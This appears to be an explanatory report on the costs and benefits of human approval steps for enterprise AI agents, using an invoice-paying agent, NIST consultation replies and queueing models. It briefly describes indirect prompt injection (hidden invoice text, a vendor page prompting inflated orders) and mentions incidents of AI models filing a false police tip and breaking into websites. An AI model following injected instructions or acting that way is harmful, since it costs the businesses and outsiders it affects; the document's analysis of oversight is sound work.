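# Approval steps for enterprise AI agents: their costs, their benefits and who pays

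## Approval steps for AI agents and the dispute about their cost

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in software, such as running commands, changing records or sending payments. An approval step holds an agent's action until a person allows or refuses it. A vendor supplies the model or the agent product, and the business that uses the agent in its own operations (the deploying company) has to decide which actions need approval.

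Companies, trade groups and safety advocates disagree about where to draw that line. Much of the disagreement is on the public record because NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The request drew more than 80 substantive replies in March 2026. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed them in *Securing AI Agent Systems* for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank.

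A hypothetical manufacturer uses an agent to process the 2,000 supplier invoices it receives each month. The agent opens each invoice, finds the matching purchase order, compares prices and quantities, enters the invoice in the accounts and releases the payment. It can also update a supplier's record if the supplier writes that its bank details have changed. Most mistakes are easy to correct later. For example, an accountant who finds an invoice in the wrong category can move it. But a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover, and if the agent accepts a false change of bank details, every later payment to that supplier will also go to the wrong account.

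The agent can make mistakes even when the software has no fault. In its reply to the consultation, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete last month's emails "and" those from a certain person. The user wants to delete only the messages that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every message that meets either. An outsider can also cause errors through indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a line of white text on an invoice, and the agent follows them. Most of the replies Wallsten and Oh Lam reviewed treat this as the leading threat.

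### The main guardrails and what they cost

A guardrail is any control that limits what an agent may do. Approval steps are the most intrusive kind. The loosest is limited permissions, which give the agent only the access its job needs. The invoice agent might be able to read purchase orders but not payroll, and to pay only suppliers on an approved list, up to a fixed sum. Anthropic likewise notes that an agent that has to pay someone need not be able to pay just anyone, but adds that technical support for such fine limits is still uneven. Staff must spend time working out what access the job requires. After that, the permissions cost little per invoice, but staff must maintain the list, and the agent cannot pay a legitimate new supplier who is not yet on it. Permissions also do not detect a forged invoice in the name of an approved supplier.

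Isolation confines the agent to a closed computing environment, often called a sandbox, from which it can reach only named systems. Builders differ on how strong the isolation should be. Cognition AI, which makes a programming agent, argued in the consultation for giving each agent a virtual machine, a complete simulated computer, because the lighter alternative shares the core of the host's operating system. The costs are initial engineering work, then computing and maintenance. Anthropic notes that the tighter the perimeter, the more freely an agent can work inside it. This benefit is limited for the invoice agent, because its payments have to take effect outside the sandbox.

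An automated check is a model or rule that allows or blocks each action in place of a person. A simple rule might hold any payment to an account whose details changed in the past month. Somebody has to write and test the rules, and each check uses some computing, but the larger running cost usually comes from false alarms, which are harmless actions that the check stops or sends for review. The benefit is measured by the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a check or a reviewer stops. Tightening a rule tends to raise both the catch rate and the number of false alarms.

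There is disagreement over whether the checker should itself be an AI model. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a safety advocacy group, Mallah (2026) argues in *NIST RFI Response* that fixed rules outside the model should come first. He accepts a supervising model only as a supplement, because whatever fools the first model may also fool the second. The evidence so far seems to support his caution for hostile inputs. Two policy groups in the consultation cited tests in which attackers who adapted their methods beat the defences more than 90% of the time.

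Under escalation, routine actions proceed and only exceptions go to a person. The manufacturer might have its finance team review any payment above $10,000, any first payment to a supplier and any change of bank details. It has to choose the thresholds, build a queue and keep someone available with the authority to decide. If 5% of invoices qualify and each takes six minutes, review takes ten hours a month. The main weakness is that nobody reviews cases that fall just under the threshold.

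Approving every action is the strictest arrangement and probably the easiest to set up, since nobody has to judge in advance which actions matter. It is also the most expensive to run. With five actions per invoice and one minute per decision, the manufacturer needs about 167 hours of review a month, roughly one full-time employee. That review may provide less oversight than the hours suggest because of approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. Anthropic, which calls it consent fatigue, warns that people facing hundreds of requests in a session get used to clicking through them. It prefers to have a person review a short plan before the agent starts. The manufacturer, for example, could approve the week's payments as a single list. The filing describes these trade-offs but does not estimate their cost.

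### Four claims against strict approval

Critics of strict approval make several claims that often run together, though each needs its own evidence.

The simplest objection to approval steps concerns reviewers' time. Review cost is the reviewer's paid time for one decision, and the total grows with every action the agent takes. Anthropic argues that if a person must approve each action, much of the gain in efficiency disappears and the person might as well do the job. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in their independence, but the arithmetic is the same whoever presents it. It is an argument against approving every action. Escalating only some actions to a reviewer, at ten hours a month, leaves most of the saving intact.

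Approval steps also cause delays. A decision that takes one minute can sit in a queue for two days, while the manufacturer loses an early-payment discount or a supplier holds back a shipment. The best-known complaints about delay come from consulting firms and concern the approval of whole projects rather than single actions. BCG describes legal, risk, security and engineering teams that each review the same proposal and reach different conclusions. It suggests sorting proposals by risk and novelty, and thinks that at least 75% could conceivably go through in hours, up to 20% in days, and only 5% to 15% would need a full expert review. Bain blames the timing, because risk officers who first see a project at the final sign-off have every reason to refuse or ask for more. Neither firm offers data on how long an agent's individual actions wait, so their complaints apply to a payment queue only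 by analogy.

BCG reports that teams frustrated by review drop good ideas, or bypass the review and create "shadow AI", meaning tools that the company does not know it is running. The cost of abandoned ideas is the hardest to see because it is never billed. Shadow AI also complicates the case for strict review, since if heavy review leads some teams to hide their agents, those agents have no guardrails. A trade group quoted by Cybersecurity Dive raised a similar concern about policy, warning that early mandates could fix security methods in place before anyone knows which work best. *CEI Comments on NIST’s Request for Information* (2026), a filing by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision, over a rigid framework.

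Small firms have a separate complaint about fixed costs. Writing rules, keeping logs and passing an audit cost nearly as much for 200 invoices a month as for 20,000. ACT | The App Association (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software developers, told NIST that its members are willing to manage risk. It argued that uncertainty, fragmented rules and high fixed costs hold them back, and that guidance that assumes a firm has a compliance department shuts them out. It asked for templates and a modest baseline, with stricter requirements only for agents that have more power to act. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, ACT was the only respondent to raise the matter directly. They take it seriously but doubt that it is a major problem yet, because so many firms compete at each layer of the market that no single firm can write the standard to suit itself.

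None of these critics wants agents to act without any approval. ACT | The App Association supports clear approval procedures for actions with serious consequences. BCG goes further and says most companies should forbid projects such as an agent that starts transactions or changes customers' account settings without human approval, using a newly adopted model and outside data. The invoice agent with no approval step comes close to that description.

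### The replies, and who makes them

Defenders of approval steps respond first by pointing to rare but very large losses. For an agent with access to money, the worst harmful action can cost thousands of times as much as the typical one. Docusign, which sells software for signing contracts, gave NIST the scenario of a $1 million renewal that goes through with no checkpoint. ServiceNow, Intuit and Okta also asked for human oversight that increases with the stakes. A review is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost. Estimating that loss requires knowing how often such failures happen as well as how large they can be, and a scenario shows only the possible size.

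Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the most prominent recent version of this argument in "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era", an essay he published on X on 10 October 2026. In corporate security, an insider risk is a danger from someone who already has legitimate access. Nadella counts AI models as insider risks even if they mean no harm. Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models* quotes his reason, which is that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He concludes that "we need to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* gives the example of a model that may recommend a payment but cannot approve or execute it.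 Accountants have long applied the same rule to people, so the clerk who enters an invoice does not also release the money.

Nadella does not ask for approval of every action. His seven principles, as listed in NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026), include a second model or other independent mechanism to verify high-impact recommendations, and what he calls an emergency brake, which lets an authorised person stop a model in the middle of a task. Unlike an approval step, the brake works only after a task has started, so it can help when an agent is halfway through deleting a thousand records but not with a single payment that leaves in under a second.

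The essay fits Microsoft's earlier positions. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) recommended controls on agents and approved spaces where staff can experiment. In the NIST consultation, the company was among the many that wanted existing security frameworks extended to agents rather than a separate regime. Microsoft also sells AI models and infrastructure to other companies, so it gains if customers come to see control as a separate purchase from intelligence.

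Mallah gives more weight to irreversible actions. He asks for explicit human authorization whenever an action is irreversible or reaches outside the company, and argues that a risk assessment that ignores reversibility will underestimate the damage. Anthropic largely agrees about irreversible actions, saying that erasing a live database or writing to a large mailing list may justify a pause even if the user's instructions seem to permit it. Mallah's condition about actions that reach outside the company is harder to apply, because every supplier payment meets it. Read literally, his rule would require a person to approve all 2,000 invoices each month, and reviewers would tire again. Approving payments in batches would reduce this problem, but reviewers would look at each payment less carefully.

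Another reply is that an agent's mistakes can harm people who had no say in how much review it gets. If the invoice agent pays a thief, the manufacturer may recover part of the money from an insurer while the real supplier is still waiting to be paid. A company that weighs only its own costs and losses will leave that harm out and choose too little review. Recent AI incidents have harmed outsiders. The Straits Times' *Microsoft CEO Nadella calls for ‘emergency brake’ on advanced AI* lists several, including a false tip that an Anthropic model submitted in a police homicide case and several break-ins at third-party websites. These incidents involved AI developers' own models, some of them in security tests, so they are poor evidence of how often an accounting agent would harm a supplier.

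The last reply to the critics is that control lets a company deploy more agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, NIST's digest of the consultation, found wide agreement that security concerns hold back adoption. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, likewise call reliability and security leading bottlenecks to the use of agents in the economy. Gerut (2025), in *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap*, reports that Dev Rishi, an executive at the security company Rubrik, met with 180 companies over four months. About half were still building prototypes and 13% were expanding their use of agents. Rishi named security and governance as the chief obstacle.

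Many of the people who make this argument sell security or campaign for it. The larger problem is that, although there is good evidence that worried companies hold back, none of these sources tests whether an approval step would reassure them more than tighter permissions or better isolation would.

### Controls a company chooses and controls the law requires

A company that sets its own approval steps can quickly drop them if they prove wasteful. It bears the review cost, keeps the savings and can treat each type of action differently. A legal requirement stays in place even if it costs the firm more than it saves. It also brings a compliance cost, which is what a firm spends to meet a rule, not counting any loss the rule prevents. But the law can protect outsiders whom the company leaves out of its own calculation. Complaints about reviewers' time and delay are mostly about chosen controls,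 which managers can fix themselves. The complaint about fixed costs is strongest against mandates, because a small firm cannot opt out of them.

The clearest mandate is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. It allows methods other than a prompt before each action. The article does not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the duties that moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the new date for the uses named in the Act's Annex III. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure as examples of these uses, and 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in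 regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Both dates are fixed, so companies cannot count on a further delay if technical standards are late.

Paying supplier invoices is not among the areas listed in these summaries, so the manufacturer would probably remain free to choose. If it used an agent to screen job applicants, the Act would require it to have competent people oversee the system. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the amendment also extends some of the relief for small and medium-sized firms, including simpler documentation and lower fines, to companies with fewer than 750 employees that stay under certain financial limits.

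Most trade associations asked NIST for a voluntary standard, a middle course between leaving the choice to companies and regulating them by law. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that such a standard would stay voluntary for long. Courts may use it to judge whether a company was negligent, federal buyers may write it into contracts, and insurers may require it before they offer cover. A small developer could then face most of the cost of a mandate even though no legislature had passed one.

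### What would settle each claim

Most of these disputes are about quantities that a company could measure.

| Claim | What to measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Review uses too much paid time | Minutes per decision and number of decisions, against hours the agent saves | Review absorbs most of the saving even under escalation |
| Delay is costly | Time from request to decision, with late fees, lost discounts and idle work | Waiting costs more than the reviewers' pay |
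| Good projects go untried | All proposals, including dropped ones, in similar units with light and heavy review | Heavy review loses more projects of equal quality |
| Fixed costs burden small firms | Set-up and yearly cost per agent action, by size of firm | Cost per action rises steeply as firms get smaller |
| Rare losses justify review | Frequency and severity of harmful actions, and the reviewers' catch rate | Prevented losses exceed the full cost of review |
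| Some actions cannot be undone | Share of each type of loss recovered, and the time it took | Recovery is low for a few identifiable types of action |
| Outsiders bear the harm | Losses to suppliers, customers and third parties, net of compensation | A large share falls outside the deploying company |
| Control allows wider use | Tasks given to agents before and after a new approval step, against similar firms without one | Use grows faster where the step exists |

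Measuring the catch rate requires planting errors, such as fake invoices with altered bank details, because a month with no problems in the logs may mean either that reviewers stopped every error or that there were none to stop. Reviewers' time and delay are easier to measure, and the manufacturer could measure both within weeks. Large losses are too rare for it to study from its own records. If one payment in 100,000 goes badly wrong, a company that makes 2,000 a month will see such a case about once in four years. Companies would have to pool their incidents, and for this purpose the disclosure of failures, another of Nadella's seven principles, may matter more than the emergency brake that made the headlines.

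## When a human review is worth its price

Whether a review of one action prevents more loss than it costs depends on four quantities: the review cost c, the chance p that the action would cause harm, the catch rate d, and the loss L if the harmful action goes through. The average loss prevented is p × d × L, so review pays when

p × d × L > c

Suppose a reviewer costs the manufacturer $90 an hour and spends one minute on each of the invoice agent's payments, so c is $1.50. Suppose also that one payment in 10,000 would go to a thief, at a loss of $50,000. The expected loss without review is then $5.00 per payment. The table compares a reviewer who catches 90% of bad payments with one who catches 13.6%, the rate in one experiment on whether people catch harmful agent actions.

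| Per payment | Catch rate 90% | Catch rate 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss prevented | $4.50 | $0.68 |
| Net result after $1.50 of review | $3.00 gain | $0.82 loss |
| Smallest L at which review pays | about $16,700 | about $110,000 |
| Net result if delay costs another $4.00 | $1.00 loss | $4.82 loss |

Across 2,000 payments a month, the better reviewer leaves the company $6,000 better off and the weaker one leaves it $1,640 worse off, although both work the same number of hours.

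The expected loss also limits how long a review can take. Even a perfect reviewer could save no more than $5.00 per payment on average, which covers three minutes and twenty seconds of the reviewer's time. Spending five minutes on every payment would lose money, though a check of that length could still be worth its cost for the few payments that look suspicious.

Other guardrails leave less for a reviewer to catch. If an automated check already stops 80% of the bad payments, p falls to one in 50,000, and a reviewer who catches 90% of the rest prevents only $0.90 of loss for $1.50 of time. So the manufacturer should compare review with the cheapest alternative control, because comparing it with no control at all overstates its value.

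### Delay and wrongly refused actions

Review has two further costs. One is the average cost of waiting, w. The other arises when a reviewer refuses a good action: if that happens to a share f of actions and each refusal loses value V, the average cost is f × V. Review then pays when

p × d × L > c + w + f × V

The $4.00 delay cost in the table could come from lost discounts. If a supplier offers 2% off a $5,000 invoice for early payment, missing the discount costs $100. If the review queue makes 4% of payments miss that discount, the average cost is $4.00 per payment. The manufacturer could avoid most of this cost by reviewing invoices as soon as they arrive. An invoice that has no discount and is due in 30 days can usually wait two days at no cost.

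Wrong refusals matter most when harm is rare. If about one payment in 10,000 is bad, a reviewer who refuses 1% of good payments will stop about 100 of them for every bad one. At $300 each in late fees and phone calls, those refusals would cancel the better reviewer's whole $3.00 gain. There is little evidence on what a wrong refusal actually costs. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system Pix, had to assume a cost of 50 reais plus 2% of the payment's value, or about 58 reais on the average payment of 414.

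A reviewer can also introduce errors. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, accounts for this by basing the rule on the error rate that remains after review. If review does not reduce the error rate, it is not justified, however large the loss from an error would be.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tests a rule of this kind, which it traces to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on machine recognition. A model predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day, and an expert can check the doubtful days. Each review cost one unit and each false alarm cost three. When a missed warm day cost five units, the review policy cost slightly more than using the model without review. When a missed day cost ten units, the policy cost 19% less, and at 100 units it cost 78% less.

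Those results assume a perfect expert. The model was right on about 93% of the days it sent for review, so an expert had to do better than that to improve overall accuracy. A simulated expert who was right 90% of the time lowered it. An expert who was right only 70% of the time still cut the average cost from about 2.6 units a day to 1.6, because missed warm days were so expensive. But adjusting the model's alarm threshold to reflect those costs, with no expert, cut the average to 0.6. The experts were simulated and the task is very different from approving payments, but the results illustrate how a mediocre reviewer can look useful until someone tries the cheaper control.

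### How many actions to leave unreviewed

Under the rule for one action, a company would review either all identical actions or none of them. That changes if one error can affect many actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads hidden instructions on a vendor's page and then places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. A false change of bank details would spread through the manufacturer's payments in the same way.

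Their model expresses the choice as a share a of actions that go ahead without review. Let h be the expected harm of one unreviewed action, which is p × L in the earlier notation, and let β measure how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The average cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first term is the cost of reviewing the rest, and the second is the harm from what nobody reviews. Leaving slightly more unreviewed saves c and adds h(1 + 2βa) of harm. If β is zero, the added harm is always h, and the cheapest choice is at one of the extremes: review everything if h exceeds c, and nothing if it is lower. If β is positive, the added harm grows as more actions go unreviewed, and the two sides can balance somewhere in between, at

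a = (c − h) / (2βh)

This formula applies only when it gives a number between 0 and 1. If h is at least as large as c, the company should review everything. If h is below c/(1 + 2β), it should review nothing, because even the last unreviewed action adds less harm than a review would cost. With β at 1.5, this lower limit is a quarter of the review cost. Darapaneni and colleagues write that full autonomy does not pay when errors spread and harm is below review cost, but that is true only if h is above the lower limit.

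The paper works through three agents with β at 1.5. For the low-stakes agent, it describes h as a third of review cost and says the company should leave 0.78 of actions unreviewed, which means reviewing about a fifth. However, the formula gives 0.78 when h is 0.3 of review cost. When h is exactly one third, it gives 0.67, so the company would review a third of actions. The optimal unreviewed share is 0.08 for the medium-stakes agent, with h at 0.8 of review cost, and zero for the high-stakes agent.

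In the model, a reviewed action costs c and does no harm, which implies that reviewers catch every error. This matters a great deal for the medium-stakes agent, where the formula calls for review of 92% of actions. If reviewers caught 13.6% of harmful actions and the errors they missed spread just as unreviewed ones do, reviewing everything would cost about 2.6c per action and reviewing nothing would cost 2.0c. Reviewing only some actions would be no cheaper than reviewing none.

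A weak reviewer can also be worth paying when errors spread, because stopping one error then prevents several losses. For the invoice agent, with h at $5.00, β at 1.5 and the same 13.6% catch rate, reviewing every payment would cost about $11.40 per payment, compared with $12.50 for reviewing none. Whether a weak reviewer is worth paying therefore depends on β, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated β or h in a real deployment.

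Limits outside the cost calculation also affect what share of actions people should review. The law may require a person to decide some cases whatever the price, and a company may have too few reviewers to reach the optimal share. The practical answer is therefore to set a separate share for each type of action.

Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under certain assumptions about how protection improves with spending, the best budget for information security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. For the invoice agent, that limit is $1.84 per payment, enough for the review but not for a $4.00 delay as well. The break-even rule would allow the better reviewer to cost up to $4.50. Gordon and Loeb's result applies to spending that a company can increase gradually, with falling returns, so it may not hold for an approval step with a fixed price. Still, a control budget well above a third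 of the expected loss probably deserves a second look.

### Choosing cases when reviewers' time is limited

Most companies will have fewer reviewers than they would like. In Lonkar's approach, the system gives each document a confidence score, which estimates the chance that all its critical facts are right, and a person reviews any document that scores below a threshold. The company looks for the threshold that minimises the total of losses on automatically accepted documents, losses that remain after review, and the cost of the reviews, subject to two limits. The share of documents sent to review, or the hours it takes, must stay within capacity, and each critical kind of error, such as a wrong amount or a wrong account number, must stay below a ceiling that the company sets beforehand.

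If the manufacturer can spare ten hours a month, it can review 600 payments at one minute each, or 30% of the total. It would set the threshold on one set of past invoices and test it on another. If it has to review 45% of payments to keep wrong account numbers below the ceiling, no threshold meets both limits. In Lonkar's scheme, the agent then does not qualify to pay automatically, and the manufacturer is not allowed to relax the limits after seeing the test results. It has to find more reviewers or narrow the agent's job. The paper is purely theoretical, so there is no evidence yet on how often real systems would fail this test.

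A single confidence threshold is crude when potential losses differ. A $1.50 review by the 90% reviewer is worth paying for if a $50,000 payment has more than a 1 in 30,000 chance of being bad. For a $500 payment, the chance must be higher than 1 in 300. Yu and colleagues show that when the number of reviews is limited, the cheapest policy is to review the cases with the largest expected saving first and stop early if the saving reaches zero. Each additional review then saves no more than the one before, so doubling the number of reviewers will usually prevent less than twice the loss.

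The ranking can also account for what a reviewer can do about a problem. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) multiply the risk of an error by its impact and by how easily a reviewer can correct it, then divide by the review cost. They tested this on 720 AI-generated answers, half of them wrong, assuming reviewers could check 20%. Ranking by risk alone found almost as many wrong answers as the full formula, but reviewers could correct only about 43 of the answers it selected, compared with 102 for the full formula. The full formula also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because many of them were hard to correct. That trade-off would suit an approval step poorly, because a reviewer can refuse a suspicious payment without knowing the right account number.

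Some systems add a second threshold, above which the software blocks the action without human review. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation? (2026)* sorts transactions by fraud score into those to approve, review or block, with separate limits on wrong approvals and wrong blocks. This saves reviewers' time on obvious fraud but makes false alarms more harmful, because no one checks a blocked payment until the customer complains.

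For a long task, someone also has to decide which stages to review. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking (2026)* frames this as a problem of minimising the error in the finished work plus the cost of the reviews. For the invoice agent, the obvious stage is just before payment, when the reviewer can see the earlier steps and the money has not left.

All these methods become harder to apply when the cost of a review changes during the day. *To Defer or Not to Defer? (2026)* treats the cost of sending a case to a person as dependent on how busy the reviewers already are, so a payment that is worth reviewing when they are free may not be worth reviewing when they have a long queue.

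### Actions that can be undone

Being able to reverse an action lowers L, because the company loses only what it cannot recover plus the cost of recovering the rest. If the manufacturer could get back two thirds of a $50,000 payment at little expense, L would fall to about $16,700, and even the 90% reviewer would only break even.

Instant payments are much harder to recover. Zeimarani and colleagues report that Pix's official recovery scheme returned about 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims in 2025. For more than half of the money, the receiving account no longer held enough to pay it back. In one case from the central bank's training material, the money left the first accounts within two to four minutes. At a 9% recovery rate, L is still $45,500 and the better reviewer prevents $4.10 of loss per payment. The recovery data come from one country's instant-payment system, and a slower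 bank transfer may leave more time to act.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes of agent action, each with a default approval policy. The accounting examples below are illustrations.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy | Accounting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Act freely | Look up a purchase order |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | Move an invoice to another category |
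| R2, compensable | A further step at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Place an order with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Change who can access the accounts |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery possible | Never act without authorisation | Email confidential prices to an outsider |

Two researchers classified 536 tools that agents can use and labeled 21.5% of them irreversible. These labels are drafts. One of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, agreed with 75 and rated another 67 tools as harder to reverse than first labeled.

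Agents seem to take irreversible actions much less often than their lists of tools would suggest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on its models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that held everywhere, companies could review every irreversible action at little cost. But an AI model classified the actions, and almost half of them were in software engineering, where saved versions make many mistakes easy to undo. The share may be much higher for agents that do other work, such as the invoice agent, for which one in five actions is a payment.

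An undo command can also fail or do new damage. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of a file always erased a colleague's later work along with the agent's edit. Deleting a database table the agent had created left the database looking exactly as it had before the agent started, but destroyed a row someone had since added. They conclude that an undo command alone does not justify letting an agent act freely. The company also needs a record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it, a tested way to do so without harming later work, and assurance that no outsider has already seen or used the result. *When Agents Act Unwatched (2026)* similarly notes that reverting a software file on one computer does not recall a version customers have already downloaded.

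Reversibility is only one part of L. An irreversible $20 payment does not justify a $1.50 review when the chance of harm is one in 10,000, and a reversible shutdown can be very expensive before anyone reverses it. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely? (2026)* scores the actions of agents that repair computer systems for reversibility, giving a configuration rollback 0.90 and a restart 0.10, then adjusts for how much of the system the action could affect. With its default threshold, a restart with the widest possible effect goes to a person, but one with a quarter of that reach runs automatically. The scores come from only 30 recovery records, and the formula omits the chance of harm and the price of review.

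A stricter policy can be worth the cost of its extra approvals even if attacks are rare. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where different policies would have paused them. A policy that stopped only high-severity actions required 1,087 approvals in 1,209 harmless runs and paused the harmful action in 9 of 29 attacks. A policy built on their classes, with an added rule for actions that could send data out, required 1,904 approvals in the same harmless runs and paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks. At $1.50 each, the extra approvals cost about $1.01 per run. With the 90% reviewer and a $50,000 loss, the stricter policy would save more than it cost if more than roughly one run in 30,000 contained such an attack. The 29 attacks were a selected group, so the real advantage may be smaller.

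### Estimating rare losses

The break-even rule is weakest because p and L are hardest to know for the losses that would justify review. A clean record is less informative than it looks. Lonkar calculates that a company needs about 2,995 independent cases without an error before it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. A common shortcut, the rule of three, approximates the 95% upper limit on the error rate as three divided by the number of clean cases.

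Suppose the manufacturer's agent makes 24,000 payments in its first year and none goes wrong. The rate of bad payments could still be anywhere from close to zero, where the 90% reviewer saves almost nothing, to one in 8,000, where the reviewer saves more than $5.60 per payment. To be confident that the rate is below one in 30,000, where this reviewer stops being worth $1.50, the company would need about 90,000 clean payments, which would take nearly four years. It would actually need more than that, because invoices from the same supplier are not independent cases. Lonkar would also have a company qualify the system again after any change to the model or its instructions, and most agents will have such a change well before four years have passed.

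The size of the loss is no easier to estimate. Suppose one bad payment in 50 costs $5 million, perhaps because false bank details go unnoticed for months, and the others cost $50,000 each. The average loss is then $149,000, and even the 13.6% reviewer is worth paying. If one payment in 10,000 is bad, the manufacturer would expect a $5 million loss about once in 21 years. Its records could easily show an average loss of $50,000 for a decade and lead it to the wrong decision.

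The rule can also change the chance of harm. If thieves learn that payments below $10,000 go through without review, they will send invoices for $9,900, and past data on small invoices will understate the risk.

Working out the break-even point is probably more useful than estimating p precisely. The manufacturer's managers may be able to judge whether the chance of a bad payment could plausibly exceed one in 30,000, even if they cannot say whether it is one in 8,000 or one in 15,000. The decision also depends on whether the firm could survive the loss. The rule counts a $50,000 loss as exactly 10,000 times as bad as a $5 one, which is reasonable for a large company that can absorb it. A small firm that would have to close might sensibly pay more for review than the expected loss it prevents, just as it does for fire insurance.

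## Models of queues and tired reviewers

The break-even rule considers each review separately and treats its cost and the reviewer's catch rate as fixed. This is reasonable if a reviewer is always free and alert. But when a few reviewers handle many actions, each review also delays other actions and may leave the reviewer less attentive during the next review.

The manufacturer would face this problem from the start if it required approval for every action, because the 167 hours of review a month would leave a full-time employee only about six hours to spare. With 5% more invoices, the backlog would grow every month until the company hired another reviewer or the existing one began to rush.

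Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs and C is the time reviewers have. Naito calls the formula an uncalibrated hypothesis but cites evidence from patent offices, where some promotions leave examiners with fewer hours for each application. After such a promotion, examiners search less and grant more patents, and fewer of those patents are valid.

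Hiring more reviewers may not solve the problem for long if the load keeps compounding. At 30% growth a year, doubling their number postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito has in mind patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit work, but a company can also limit the load by running fewer agents.

### How long a task waits

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from the 1930s to teams that check AI output. The average time a task waits before anyone starts on it is

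W = λq / (2C(C − λm))

- λ is the number of tasks that arrive per hour.
- m is the average human time per task, including review and any later correction.
- q is the average of the squared human time per task, also called the second moment. It rises sharply if a few tasks take much longer than the rest.
- C is the hours of human attention the team can supply per hour.

The formula works only if λm is less than C. Otherwise work arrives at least as fast as the team can do it, and the wait grows without limit.

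Suppose one of the manufacturer's accountants settles disputed invoices, so C is 1. By hand, a dispute takes one hour on average, and the times vary enough to make q 1.25. With an agent's help, the accountant spends 0.3 hours reviewing a proposed settlement. In 10% of cases, an error gets past the review and later takes five hours to fix. The average human time is 0.3 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.8 hours, a saving of 20%. But q rises to 2.89, because one dispute in ten takes 5.3 hours.

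| Disputes per hour | Method | Average time left on the job in progress | Accountant's free time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | By hand | 0.31 hours | 50% | 0.63 hours |
| 0.5 | With the agent | 0.72 hours | 60% | 1.20 hours |
| 0.95 | By hand | 0.59 hours | 5% | 11.9 hours |
| 0.95 | With the agent | 1.37 hours | 24% | 5.7 hours |

A new dispute first waits for the accountant to finish the job in progress. The average time left on that job, counting zero when the accountant is idle, is λq/2. Long jobs have a large effect on this average because a new dispute is more likely to arrive during one and then has longer to wait. The new dispute also waits for any others ahead of it, so the formula divides this average by the share of the accountant's time that is free.

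At 0.5 disputes an hour, the agent raises the accountant's free time only from 50% to 60%. This doesn't make up for the occasional five-hour correction, so the average wait nearly doubles even though the average dispute takes less work. At 0.95 an hour, an accountant working by hand has almost no free time to clear a backlog. The agent increases that free time almost fivefold, while the time left on the job in progress slightly more than doubles, so the wait falls by half. The two methods give the same wait at about 0.87 disputes an hour.

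At 1.1 disputes an hour, the accountant cannot keep up by hand. The backlog grows without limit unless more than 45% of disputes go through the agent, and if all of them do, the average wait is about 13 hours. Bartolucci and Vivo also prove that when tasks are all alike and the team can keep up with either method alone, no mixture of the two gives a shorter wait than using only the better one. A mixture makes more sense if the agent handles some kinds of dispute better than others.

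A company that counts only the 0.3 hours of review and forgets the corrections will calculate a wait of less than two minutes at 0.5 disputes an hour, when the true figure is 72 minutes. If another department or the supplier makes the corrections instead of the accountant, the wait for the accountant really will be that short.

The formula also assumes that disputes arrive independently, whereas invoices often come in bursts. Bartolucci and Vivo expect bursts to make the problem of long corrections worse, but their own approximation for bursts does not show this in the dispute example. If the gaps between arrivals varied twice as much as the basic formula assumes, the average wait at 0.5 disputes an hour would be about 2.1 hours by hand and 2.0 hours with the agent. Bursts lengthen both queues, but they also make the accountant's extra free time more valuable.

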